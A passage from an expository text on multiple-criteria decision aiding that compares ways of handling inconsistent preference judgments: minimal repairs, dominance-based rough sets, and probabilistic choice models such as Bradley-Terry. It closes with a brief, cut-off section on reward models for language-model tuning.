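One way to find repairs is to use an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each earlier constraint *i* gets a switch yᵢ, which is 0 or 1. The program adds a very large number times yᵢ to the side of the constraint that has to be larger, so the constraint always holds when yᵢ is 1, which has the same effect as deleting it. The program then minimises the sum of the switches to find a repair with as few deletions as possible. To find the next repair, the analyst adds a condition that forbids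 deleting all the constraints in the repair just found together, and runs the program again. This continues until no repair is left or the repairs exceed a size the analyst has chosen.

The other method needs only ordinary linear programs. Mousseau and colleagues demonstrate both methods on eight constraints with two unknowns. The first seven are consistent, and the eighth requires 0.6x₁ + x₂ to be at least 55. The analyst maximizes this expression subject to the first seven constraints and notes which of them prevent a larger value. Any repair that keeps constraint 8 must remove at least one of those, so the search only has to consider those deletions at that step.

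| Constraints removed | Largest value of 0.6x₁ + x₂ | Constraints that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.86 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 54.35 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 53.23 | 2 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 70.00 | Repair found |
| 2, 3 | 57.18 | Repair found |
| 3, 4 | 53.50 | 2 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 54.44 | 2 and 6 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 55.12 | Repair found |

Withdrawing constraint 8 itself is also a minimal repair, which makes four in total: {8}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. From these we can derive the five minimal conflicts, which are {2, 3, 8}, {2, 4, 8}, {2, 5, 8}, {2, 6, 8} and {1, 3, 8}.

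Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019), in *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, find the source of contradictions without any optimisation. They rewrite each inequality as a lower or upper bound on one of its unknowns, then combine every lower bound with every upper bound to eliminate that unknown. They also record which two inequalities produced each new one. For the flats, R over S requires *l* ≥ *q* + ε, and P over Q requires *l* ≤ *q* − ε. Combining the two gives *q* + ε ≤ *q* − ε, which is false for any positive ε, and they can use the record to trace this contradiction to the two examples. The number of combinations can grow quickly. Discarding redundant inequalities limits this growth, but some conflicts may then go unnoticed.

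Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues use a bank's data on 39 firms to illustrate the conversation these tools are meant to support. They took the data from a real application and made up the decision maker's answers. The task is to sort the firms into five classes, from class 1 (high risk of failure) to class 5 (low risk), with a method called ELECTRE TRI. Each criterion has a weight, and a firm reaches a class if the criteria on which it is good enough for that class have enough combined weight. The decision maker has said that criterion 2 weighs at least as much as most of the others and criterion 3 at least as much as criterion 4. They have also put firm 1 in class 5 and firm 28 in class 1. They now want to put firm 31 in class 2, but no set of weights fits all these judgments.

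The search finds three ways to restore consistency, each by changing one statement. The decision maker can reconsider the judgment about firm 31, the judgment about firm 1, or the claim about criteria 3 and 4. They decide that firm 31 could also belong to class 3, which restores consistency. Then they notice that the model allows firm 39 only in class 4, and wonder why it cannot be in class 3. To find out, the analyst adds "firm 39 is in class 3" as a test and checks which statements it conflicts with. Putting firm 39 in class 3 would require giving up either the judgment about firm 1 or the claim that criterion 2 outweighs criterion 6. The judgment about firm 1 has now appeared in two conflicts, which is a good reason to review it.

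### Loosening an example instead of deleting it

Deleting an example discards more information than necessary if the decision maker was nearly right. Someone who put a firm in class 2 may be unsure whether it belongs in class 2 or 3 but certain that it does not belong in class 5. Mousseau and colleagues (2006) therefore widen the range of allowed classes instead. They split each assignment into "at least this class" and "at most this class", and add weaker versions of both as separate constraints. The existing search for minimal repairs then works unchanged. If it removes "at most class 2" but keeps "at most class 3", the decision maker has loosened their answer by only one class.

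In their example, the decision maker assigns 11 alternatives to five classes, and the assignments and their weaker versions produce 41 constraints. There are 11 minimal ways out. The smallest removes eight constraints, which amounts to loosening five of the assignments:

| Alternative | Original class | Loosened to |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 or 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 26 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 31 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
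| 35 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 3 |

Some of these changes are large. The assignment of alternative 30 changes from the worst class to any class except the best, so little remains of the original judgment. The largest repair removes 25 constraints, and few people would want to read through it. With so many possible repairs, the order in which the analyst presents them matters.

Mousseau and colleagues suggest asking how confident the decision maker is in each assignment. In the example, the decision maker is absolutely confident about alternative 35, quite confident about four others and not so confident about the remaining six. One method first looks for repairs that change only the least confident answers, then allows changes to the middle group, and finally to the most confident answers. No repair in the example changes only the least confident answers, but some keep the assignment of alternative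 35, and these now rank ahead of the repair that removes eight constraints. A second method gives each removed constraint a penalty that grows with confidence and ranks repairs by total penalty. With penalties of 1, 2 and 3, a repair that removes nine constraints also ranks ahead of the one that removes eight.

Conclusions can be graded by how confident the decision maker is in the examples behind them. Greco and colleagues imagine a chief executive hiring a sales manager. He confidently ranks four candidates whose interviews he attended, then adds Martin and El Mrabat, whom he has not interviewed. No additive function fits all his judgments, because his tie between Ferret and Frechet conflicts with his comparison of Fourny and El Mrabat. He removes El Mrabat because he never interviewed him. The method then shows which conclusions follow from the interviews alone and which depend on his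 less certain opinion of Martin.

The exchange is realistic, but the algebra seems to be wrong. An additive function can reproduce the executive's whole ranking from the published scores if the function for each criterion can be nonlinear. He dropped a candidate from his ranking because of a conflict that did not exist, and someone who trusted the software would have had no reason to object.

### Revise, tolerate or enrich

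When no additive function fits the examples, Hüllermeier and Słowiński list three responses: revising the examples, tolerating some error, or using a richer model. The first two are familiar from UTA. To tolerate error in robust ordinal regression, Greco and colleagues apply the tests for necessary and possible preference to every function whose total error stays within a limit slightly above the minimum. The results will then fail to confirm at least one of the decision maker's own comparisons. In the flats example, some of the tolerated functions favour quiet and others favour light, so the order of R and S and the order of P and Q are both open.

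A richer model can allow criteria to interact. One option is the Choquet integral, a weighted average in which groups of criteria have their own weights, but it requires all criteria to share a scale. A more flexible option starts with the usual additive sum, then adds a bonus for each pair of good scores that are worth more together than separately and subtracts a penalty for each pair that are worth less. The full model is too general for practical use, so Hüllermeier and Słowiński advise considering only a few pairs of criteria.

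One bonus is enough for the flats. Let top scores for quiet, light and closeness be worth 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30, and add 0.15 when both light and closeness are at their best:

| Flat | Quiet | Light | Closeness | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| P | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

This gives the original ranking, R, S, P, Q, without any error. The bonus only has to be greater than 0.05, the amount by which quiet is worth more than light. A decision maker might recognise their own preferences here. Perhaps they need quiet when the office is far away because they work from home, but would like some sun in a flat near work, where they only sleep and eat breakfast.

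However, a different interaction can fit the examples equally well. Suppose instead that top scores are worth 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40, and that a flat loses 0.15 if it is both very quiet and very close. R, S, P and Q are then worth 0.75, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.35, which is the same ranking. But the function with the bonus puts S above a quiet, light flat far from work (0.60 to 0.55), while the function with the penalty puts S below it (0.65 to 0.75). The analyst cannot tell from the examples which function is right, and so has to ask for another comparison or a reason.

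No interaction of this kind helps with T and W in the sorting task, because in this model a better score cannot reduce the total value, even with a penalty.

How the decision maker responds to the clash in the ranking can determine the advice they get. For the new flats (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), the results are:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Give up R over S | (3, 1, 2) is necessarily preferred |
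| Give up P over Q | (1, 3, 2) is necessarily preferred |
| Keep both and tolerate the error | Open |
| Add a bonus for light with closeness | Open until the decision maker says how large the bonus is at middling closeness |

The two revisions produce firm but opposite recommendations. "Necessary" only means that a conclusion follows from the remaining examples and the additive form. If the decision maker gave up the wrong example, the method will report the wrong preference as necessary.

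### The cheapest repair

This makes it worrying that people may simply accept whichever repair takes the least effort. A tired or deferential person who is told that their answers are inconsistent can dismiss the message by clicking the first repair in the list. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues put the smallest repairs at the top because they expect decision makers to consider simpler solutions first. That order is sensible, but the number of examples in a repair is poor evidence of which examples are mistaken.

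Suppose the decision maker compared three pairs of flats far from work, choosing quiet over light each time, and one pair near work, choosing light over quiet. If the three distant comparisons all conflict with the nearby one, the smallest repair deletes the nearby one, and with it the only sign that closeness to work changes how the person weighs light against quiet. If the analyst had instead shown three pairs near work and one far away, the smallest repair would have deleted the distant comparison, even though the person's preferences were the same.

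If people accept easy repairs, their reaction also stops being a good test of whether the inconsistency was a mistake. The reason for asking them was that someone with a good reason for both answers would refuse to change either. But if some people change an answer just because they give in, the record doesn't distinguish them from people who have spotted a mistake. The logistics expert in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, who resolved a contradiction by rating Latvia and Greece as equal, may have decided that the two countries were equally good, or may have mainly wanted to end the conflict and chosen a tie as the obvious compromise.

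The methods contain some protection against this. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues also list larger repairs, because a person may prefer to drop two unimportant statements and keep one important one. Confidence levels help too, especially if the analyst collects them before any conflict appears, when the decision maker has no reason yet to understate their confidence in an inconvenient answer. The analyst can also ask for the reason behind each conflicting judgment before showing any repairs, and offer a change of model alongside the deletions. These precautions seem worthwhile, but they take time, and part of the appeal of learning from examples was that it requires little effort from people.

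How often people give in when a computer tells them they have contradicted themselves, and whether they then correct the right answer, are empirical questions. The illustrations of these methods provide no evidence on either, because the chief executive is hypothetical, the bank's decision maker is fictitious, and the answers about democracy and the 11 assignments are assumed. The illustrations show only that software can find and explain a conflict. For now, it seems reasonable to count a revision as the correction of a mistake only if the person can say what the mistake was.

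Sometimes the decision maker can't be consulted, as when the same kinds of conflict appear in a website's log of past purchases. An analyst can still compute and apply the smallest repair, but without the customer's judgment this is again error minimisation, with error measured by the number of deleted examples instead of in units of value.

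## Inconsistency as information to be kept in the model

Suppose the decision maker rejected flat W because its walls are damp, and nobody recorded damp as a criterion. Then accepting T and rejecting W were both sound, although W scores better. If the analyst deletes the judgment on W, the model will recommend other flats with W's scores, including damp ones. Deleting the judgment on T instead will make the model reject flats that the person would happily live in. A value function that gives T and W equal values hides the missing criterion.

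Salvatore Greco, Benedetto Matarazzo and Roman Słowiński have argued since the late 1990s that the analyst should keep both of two conflicting examples and treat similar cases as doubtful. Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo (2012) write in *Rough Set and Rule-Based Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that conflicting examples "cannot be simply considered as noise or error". They imagine a school committee that grades pupils' general achievement from their marks in mathematics and physics, and gives one pupil a lower grade than another who has worse marks. The committee may have heard a tutor's opinion that isn't in the data, changed its mind halfway through about the importance of mathematics, or simply hesitated. In each case the conflict shows where the marks are not enough to predict the grade, and deleting or averaging the examples loses that information.

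### Finding the doubtful examples

Their method, the dominance-based rough set approach, assumes only that a better score should never lead to a worse class. It needs no weights or value curves. For a sorting task, it works as follows:

1. The analyst groups the classes into unions. An upward union contains everything in a given class or better, and a downward union everything in a given class or worse. With two classes, these are simply the accepted flats and the rejected flats.
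2. For each example *x*, the analyst lists the examples that score at least as well as *x* on every criterion, written D⁺(x), and those that score no better than *x* on any criterion, written D⁻(x). Both lists include *x* itself. They are called dominance cones, because on a graph of the scores each one fills a region that opens out from *x*.
3. An example certainly belongs to an upward union if everything in D⁺(x) belongs to it. These examples form the union's lower approximation.
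4. An example possibly belongs to an upward union if at least one member of D⁻(x) belongs to it. These examples form the upper approximation.
5. The boundary is the upper approximation minus the lower one. For downward unions, D⁺ and D⁻ swap roles.

The four flats from the sorting task give this result:

| Flat | Scores | Judgment | D⁺ | D⁻ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 3, 3, 3 | accept | Z | Z, W, T, V | Certainly acceptable |
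| T | 2, 2, 2 | accept | T, W, Z | T, V | Boundary |
| W | 3, 2, 2 | reject | W, Z | W, T, V | Boundary |
| V | 1, 1, 1 | reject | V, T, W, Z | V | Certainly rejected |

T is not in the lower approximation of "accept" because its D⁺ contains W, a rejected flat. W is in the upper approximation because its D⁻ contains T, an accepted flat. The quality of approximation is the share of examples that lie outside every boundary, here 2/4.

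With more classes, a conflict still leaves some information. Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part II*, give an example with four classes. An alternative scoring (1, 2) is in class 3, while one scoring (3, 2) is in class 2, a worse class, even though it dominates the first. The resulting rules place both in class 2 or 3, which excludes the best and worst classes.

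Zdzisław Pawlak introduced the original rough sets in 1982 for data whose attributes have no better or worse end, such as colour. In his version, two examples conflict only if they have identical descriptions and belong to different classes. T and W differ in quiet, so his method would find no conflict between them, and the quality would be 4/4. It could then produce the rules "if quiet is 2, accept" and "if quiet is 3 and light is 2, reject", which would lead someone to turn down a flat for being quieter. Replacing identity with dominance reveals the conflict and removes the need to cut numerical scales into intervals first.

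### From approximations to rules

The analyst next looks for "if, then" rules that describe the approximations. A certain rule comes from a lower approximation, a possible rule from an upper one, and an approximate rule from the boundary. The flats give rules such as these:

| Type | Rule | Flats that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | If light is at least 3, accept | Z |
| Certain | If quiet is at most 1, reject | V |
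| Possible | If light is at least 2, possibly accept | Z, T, W |
| Possible | If light is at most 2, possibly reject | V, T, W |
| Approximate | If light is exactly 2, accept or reject | T, W |

DOMLEM, an algorithm that Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński published with Jerzy Stefanowski in 2001, is a common way to find a small set of rules. To describe the certainly acceptable flats, it tries single conditions of the form "this score is at least *r*". For each condition, it calculates what share of the flats that meet it are certainly acceptable, and it keeps the condition with the highest share. "Quiet at least 3" has a share of one half, because W meets it as well as Z. "Light at least 3" has a share of one, so it needs no further condition. If no single condition is enough, the algorithm adds more until only certainly acceptable flats meet them all, then drops any unnecessary ones. It sets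 aside the flats that the rule covers and repeats the process for the rest.

The acceptance rule could equally have been "closeness at least 3" instead of "light at least 3", and the rejection rule could have used any of the three criteria. The examples give no reason to prefer one rule to another, but the choice affects how new flats are classified. Flat Q from the ranking task, which scores (1, 3, 1), is light enough for the acceptance rule and noisy enough for the rejection rule. The two rules contradict each other here even though both are "certain", which means only that no example contradicts them. Slowinski and colleagues describe a scoring formula for such cases, which weighs how many examples support the rules on each side, but for Q both classes score zero. If the algorithm had picked closeness for the acceptance rule, Q would have met only the condition for rejection.

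Rules are attractive because people can read and challenge them. A decision maker who sees "if light is at least 3, accept" can object that a bright flat beside a motorway is no use to them. That problem is harder to see from a value curve. But Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Słowiński warn in *Additive Preference Model with Piecewise Linear Components Resulting from Dominance-based Rough Set Approximations* that with many numerical criteria and classes, there may be too many rules for anyone to understand.

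They keep the boundary but replace the rules with value functions. Each example gets the lowest and the highest class that its conflicts allow. T and W both range from "reject" to "accept", while Z and V keep their single classes. Labelling every example with its lowest class gives one consistent set, and using the highest classes gives another. The analyst then fits an additive function to each set. For the flats, the sum of the scores works for both sets, with different cut-offs. A flat that totals 8 or more is certainly acceptable, one below 5 is certainly not, and anything in between is doubtful.

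### Rankings and pairwise comparisons

For rankings, the method sorts pairs of alternatives instead of single alternatives. The decision maker says for each ordered pair (*x*, *y*) whether *x* is at least as good as *y*. One pair dominates another if the advantage of its first alternative over its second is at least as large on every criterion. Two answers conflict when the dominating pair gets "no" and the dominated pair gets "yes".

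Applied to the ranking R, S, P, Q, this picks out exactly the judgments that no additive function could fit:

| Pair (x, y) | Quiet | Light | Closeness | Is x at least as good as y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, S | −2 | +2 | 0 | Yes |
| Q, P | −2 | +2 | 0 | No |
| P, Q | +2 | −2 | 0 | Yes |
| S, R | +2 | −2 | 0 | No |

These four pairs form the boundary, and the other eight ordered pairs conflict with nothing, so the quality is 8/12. One certain rule, supported by four pairs, is that a flat two points closer to work is at least as good as the other. UTA also treated quiet and light as nearly equal, but here the analyst can see that the examples about them conflict.

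All this depends on treating differences in scores as meaningful. If the analyst trusts only the order of the scores, a pair (*x*, *y*) dominates a pair (*w*, *z*) when *x* is at least as good as *w* on every criterion and *y* is no better than *z* on any. Any complete ranking that respects dominance then produces no conflicts, and the quality for the four flats rises to 1. The rules can also express the pattern behind the ranking. Under one rule, a flat with top scores for light and closeness is at least as good as any flat with the lowest score for light. Under another, a flat with a top score for quiet is at least as good as any flat far from work. The same ranking can therefore be one-third doubtful or fully coherent, depending on how the analyst decides beforehand to treat the scales.

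When the analyst applies such rules to new alternatives, a pair may meet the conditions of rules for "yes", for "no", for both or for neither. Slowinski and colleagues keep "both" apart from "neither", since contradictory evidence differs from no evidence. To get a full ranking, they compute a net flow score for each alternative. An alternative gains one point for every other alternative that some rule places no higher than it, and one point for every alternative that some rule places below it. It loses one point for every alternative that some rule places no lower than it, and one point for every alternative that some rule places above it.

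They illustrate this with a made-up company that owns eight warehouses and wants to buy more. The criteria are the sales staff, the quality of the goods and the location, and a warehouse counts as at least as good as another if its return on equity is no more than two percentage points lower. Of the 64 ordered pairs, 36 fall into the boundary. Warehouses 1 and 7 score the same on every criterion, but their returns are 10.35 and 15 per cent, so warehouse 1 does not count as at least as good as warehouse 7. This inconsistency puts even the comparison of each warehouse with itself into the boundary.

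The procedure still ranks ten warehouses for sale, with two tied for first. Slowinski and colleagues call this "a clear recommendation", but it looks less clear on inspection. Both winners have goods of "good" quality, a grade that none of the company's own eight warehouses reached, so the recommendation extrapolates beyond anything the managers have seen. The net flow score also reduces contradictory evidence to a single number, so someone who reads only the final ranking cannot tell how much of the data was in doubt.

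### Thirty-nine firms and nine rules

Slowinski and colleagues published an application that uses data from ETEVA, a Greek industrial bank. The bank's financial manager sorted 39 firms by bankruptcy risk, rating 20 acceptable, 10 uncertain and 9 non-acceptable. Twelve criteria describe each firm. Six are financial ratios, and the other six are graded judgments of things like the managers' work experience and the firm's technical facilities.

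The data contained no violation of dominance, so the quality was 1 and the boundary was empty. The full list came to 279 rules, but nine were enough to reproduce every one of the manager's decisions. Among them were:

- If net income is at least 3.5 per cent of net worth and the managers' experience is at least "high", the firm is acceptable (20 firms).
- If the managers' experience is at most "medium", the firm is uncertain or worse (18 firms).
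- If net income is at most 3.3 per cent of net worth and the managers' experience is at most "low", the firm is non-acceptable (5 firms).

Another of the nine seems to contain a misprint, because it classifies 27 firms as acceptable when the manager accepted only 20. The scores in the data show that its conclusion should be "uncertain or better".

These rules summarise the decisions well without establishing how the financial manager made them. They suggest that the financial manager relied heavily on the experience of the firms' managers, which was high or very high in all 20 acceptable firms and in only one of the other 19. But the same data support other explanations. Eighteen minimal sets of criteria separate the three classes perfectly, four of them leave out experience, and no criterion appears in all eighteen.

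The bank's data are also a poor test of the argument for keeping inconsistencies, because they contain none. A quality of 1 also does not mean that the rules will predict new decisions well. Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo (2002), in *Axiomatization of utility, outranking and decision rule preference models for multiple-criteria classification problems*, stress that quality measures only how unambiguously the criteria separate the examples already in the data.

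### When one mistake spreads

Under the strict definition of certainty, a single error can make many examples uncertain. Suppose that a decision maker sorts twenty flats, this time on finer scales. They mean to accept ten, each of which dominates the next, and to reject ten others that dominate none of these. By accident they click "reject" on the best flat. It dominates the nine accepted flats, so all nine join it in the boundary. The quality falls from 1 to 10/20, and no certainly acceptable flat remains from which to derive a rule. The methods that look for a minimal repair would have traced the problem to one example.

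In large data sets, this would happen often. If one judgment in fifty is a slip and a hundred other good flats dominate a given flat, the chance that none of the hundred is wrongly rejected is about 13 per cent. Slowinski and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to tolerate a limited share of contrary examples, particularly in large tables. In the variable-consistency version, an accepted flat counts as certain if at least a share *l* of the flats in its D⁺ are accepted too. The strict version is the case *l* = 1. Each rule then has a confidence level, the share of the examples meeting its condition that also fit its conclusion.

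With *l* = 0.8, the six worst of the nine flats leave the boundary. The flat just below the misjudged one has only itself and that flat in its D⁺, so its share is one half. The flat at the bottom has nine accepted flats and one rejected one, so its share is 0.9. The better flats therefore remain in doubt while the worse ones are certain. Slowinski and colleagues acknowledge this general defect of the simple share when they compare it with several alternatives. One alternative divides the number of rejected flats in D⁺ by the total number of accepted flats. This gives 1/9 for each of the nine, so a limit of 0.15 admits them all.

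A stochastic version estimates the probability that each flat is acceptable. The estimates are the probabilities with the smallest squared distance from the actual judgments, under the condition that a flat never has a lower probability than one it dominates. All ten flats in the example get 0.9, including the one the decision maker rejected.

| Version | Flats left in the boundary | Quality |
|---|---|---|
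| Strict | The misjudged flat and all nine below it | 10/20 |
| At least 80 per cent of D⁺ accepted | The misjudged flat and the three just below it | 16/20 |
| Rejected flats in D⁺ at most 15 per cent of all accepted flats | The misjudged flat | 19/20 |
| Probability at least 0.8 | None, because the misjudged flat now counts as acceptable | 20/20 |

The stochastic version gets the right answer here, but by averaging nine acceptances and one rejection, which is what the original argument was against. If the best flat had damp walls, the same calculation would overrule a good judgment. As an analyst relaxes the strict condition, the approach comes closer to treating conflicts as error or chance.

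The relaxed versions can also hide a conflict in a small data set. Two of the three flats in T's D⁺ are accepted, and two of the three in W's D⁻ are rejected. With *l* = 0.65, T counts as certainly acceptable and W as certainly rejected, and the quality is 1, although nobody has explained why the better flat is the rejected one.

### How general are rules?

Slowinski (2023) describes the rule model as the most general of the three main families of preference models. The other two are value functions and outranking relations. An outranking relation combines comparisons on each criterion into a judgment that one alternative is at least as good as another. ELECTRE TRI belongs to the outranking family.

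The claim goes back to a theorem that Slowinski and colleagues published in 2002. The theorem assumes that each criterion has a consistent direction when a person sorts alternatives. If changing score *x* to score *y* on a criterion puts one alternative in a worse class, then changing *y* to *x* must never put another alternative in a worse class. The gourmet's taste in wine violates this condition, because changing red to white spoils the beef and changing white to red spoils the fish. Rules can still cover that case if the analyst treats wine as an attribute with no better or worse end.

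This condition is much weaker than preference independence. Suppose someone accepts a flat if it is quiet and light, or if it is close to work and cheap, but not if it is only quiet and close, or only light and cheap. Two rules describe these choices exactly, but no additive function can, because it would give the two accepted flats the same total value as the two rejected ones, while each accepted flat must reach the cut-off and each rejected flat must fall short of it.

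But the theorem puts rules on the same level as the other two families. When its condition holds, a set of rules exists, and so do a suitable outranking relation and a value function that may combine the criteria in any way as long as a better score never lowers the total. In their survey, Belahcène and colleagues likewise find that the rule model is equivalent to the general model of sorting that respects dominance, and to a version of ELECTRE TRI with an unlimited number of reference profiles per class. Rules need weaker axioms than an additive function or ordinary ELECTRE TRI, but not weaker axioms than value functions or outranking relations in general.

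The remaining advantage is that an approximate rule can cover both of the contradictory examples, T and W, which no single value function can. But it does so by leaving their class undecided. Dembczyński and colleagues get the same result with two value functions, so the approximations preserve the conflict, and rules are one way of writing them down.

Belahcène and colleagues also point out that decision makers usually supply few examples, which leave too much of a very general model undetermined. They suggest that a simpler model may sometimes be the better choice, even if it misses some of the examples. With only four examples, the flexible model produced two opposite "certain" rules, and Flat Q met the conditions of both.

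### What caused the conflict?

T and W end up in the boundary whether the decision maker misclicked, hesitated or noticed damp in W. A misclick needs correcting and damp needs adding as a criterion, while real hesitation is a reason to leave the class open. The boundary shows the analyst which examples to check, but finding the cause requires other evidence, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the decision maker.

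If that is impossible, the pattern of conflicts may help. Conflicts that mostly involve ground-floor flats suggest that something about the ground floor matters, whereas slips should be scattered more evenly. The analyst should be careful about testing such a guess by adding the criterion and checking whether the quality improves, because in the strict version an extra criterion can only remove cases of dominance, so it can never lower the quality. Any criterion on which T happens to beat W will remove their conflict, even one as irrelevant as the house number.

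"Accept or reject" is a useful answer when a letting agent can show a client both T and W and let the client decide. A program that has to accept or reject flats by itself needs a further rule for doubtful cases, such as rejecting them all. The choice of rule depends on how bad it is to miss a good flat compared with taking a damp one, which can't be learned from the examples.

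## Inconsistency as random noise in choice

Someone who compares the same two flats on ten evenings might pick the first flat seven times. The methods described so far would treat the other three answers as errors, ask the person about them, or class the pair as doubtful. The analyst can also use the split to estimate how strongly the person prefers the first flat. A person who thought it much better would have picked it every time, and a person with no preference would have picked it about five times. If all ten answers had agreed, the analyst would learn which flat the person prefers but not by how much.

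To measure the distance, the analyst needs a model of how often a person with given values picks the worse option. In such a model the values are fixed but each choice is partly random, so contradictory answers help measure the distance. More answers make the measurement more precise.

### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

The psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, started from the fact that people who judge samples of handwriting give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He supposed that the impression a sample makes varies around a typical value, and that people choose whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the distance between the two typical values is

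S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each impression varies, r is the correlation between them, and x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of the first sample, converted into standard deviations. If the impressions vary equally and independently, the formula reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41x₁₂, in units of σ. The first flat is then 0.74 units ahead if it wins seven times out of ten, and 1.81 units ahead if it wins nine.

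Pairs that produce many contradictions give the most reliable distances. One more win in a hundred comparisons adds 0.04 units to the distance if the first flat already has 55 wins, but 0.39 units if it has 98. A single slip therefore changes the distance far more for a lopsided pair, so Thurstone gave such pairs less weight. He also pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the shares count similar judgments, not correct ones. Handwriting, for example, has no outside standard of excellence, so a person's typical judgment has to serve as the standard.

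Most later work uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this version to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each alternative has a positive strength π, and A beats B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). An alternative with twice the strength of its rival wins two times out of three. If the strength is exp(βU), where U is the value of the alternative, the probability becomes

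P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

The parameter β determines how sharply choices respond to differences in value:

| Difference in value | β = 2 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is large, they choose the better option almost every time. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) calls β the "rationality constant". Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the difference in value, so a careful person who sees small differences looks the same as a careless person who sees large ones. By convention, additive values run from 0 to 1, which fixes the scale and lets the analyst estimate β if it is the same for every comparison.

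R. Duncan Luce extended the model to larger sets in 1959. His choice axiom requires the odds between two alternatives to stay the same regardless of which other alternatives are available, so each alternative's chance of being chosen is proportional to its strength. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), Luce's rule is equivalent to a Thurstone model with a different noise distribution, the double-exponential. The Bradley-Terry model is Luce's rule for two alternatives. Hamilton and colleagues note that the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar results in practice.

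The axiom itself is more questionable. If a person is choosing between two equally good flats and is then also offered an exact copy of the first, Luce's rule cuts the second flat's chance of being chosen from one half to one third, although the person's opinion of it hasn't changed. The Portuguese car buyers may be another exception. If some of them avoided whichever car was the most expensive, the odds between two cars depended on the third.

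For pairs, the model also implies that odds multiply. If a person chooses A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot describe someone who usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, but it does allow for occasional cycles. When someone compares three equally good flats in pairs, their three choices have eight equally likely results. Two of these are cycles, so a cycle will occur by chance a quarter of the time.

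### The flats as noisy choices

The decision maker preferred flat R to S and P to Q, which no additive function can reproduce. Let *d* again be quiet's advantage over light. An additive model with logistic noise gives the choice of R over S probability 1 / (1 + exp(βd)) and the choice of P over Q probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). These add up to 1, so if the first is *p*, the likelihood (the probability of both choices) is p(1 − p). It cannot exceed 0.25, and unless β is zero, it reaches 0.25 only when quiet and light are worth the same.

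In the sorting task, suppose the chance of accepting a flat rises with its value. W is at least as good as T on everything, so it is at least as likely to be accepted, and the probability of accepting T and rejecting W cannot exceed 0.25. This is the same limit as for the conflict in the ranking, although the violation of dominance looked half as serious as that conflict when measured by UTA's total error.

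A likelihood of 0.25 is not low enough to rule out the additive model. Adding a bonus for light near work can make both answers in the ranking almost certain and bring the likelihood close to 1, but a factor of four is weak evidence. Having the decision maker repeat each comparison, say ten times, would settle the matter. If the answers split about evenly, the decision maker is close to indifferent between quiet and light. If they choose R nine times out of ten and P nine times out of ten, the best additive model gives these answers a probability of about one in a million. A model that allows each pair its own probability makes them about 1,600 times more likely. Neither the minimum error nor the boundary could distinguish near-indifference from a firm preference that depends on closeness to work.

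This is the best argument for treating choices as random, but it relies on the ten answers being independent. People remember what they said last time, and someone who repeats an earlier answer to appear consistent has not provided a new measurement.

The model is also hard to fit to choices that never contradict each other. If one flat wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, because a larger value always makes those wins more likely. Hamilton and colleagues therefore require that, for every way of dividing the alternatives into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Choices that all follow a single ranking never meet this condition. Analysts usually avoid the problem by penalizing large values.

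### Comparisons as training data

Preference learning is also a branch of machine learning that aims to predict comparisons the program has not seen. The program adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which measures how poorly the model's predictions match the training examples. As with flexible value curves, a very low loss can be a sign of overfitting.

As in robust ordinal regression, each comparison becomes a condition on a scoring function *f*. If *f* is a weighted sum, the program can subtract the rejected alternative's scores from the preferred one's and look for weights that make the weighted sum of the differences positive. Ranking then becomes the more familiar problem of sorting examples into two classes. For the flats, R minus S and P minus Q are opposites, so no weights can satisfy both comparisons.

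With the logistic formula, the program can fit probabilities instead of requiring every condition to hold, and *f* need not be a weighted sum. In 1989, Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of states, each labeled with the better state. The network had two identical halves, so after training, one half could score a single state. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe this work and a 2002 study in which Thorsten Joachims used clicks on search results as comparisons. Someone who clicks on a link presumably prefers it to nearby links they skipped. Clicks are noisy data, but a search engine can collect huge numbers of them without asking users anything.

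### Reward models for language models

The same approach is now central to tuning language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collect comparisons between responses, train a reward model to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so its responses earn higher rewards. A constraint keeps the model from drifting too far from the original.

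The reward model takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number r(x, y). For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, training minimises

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))],

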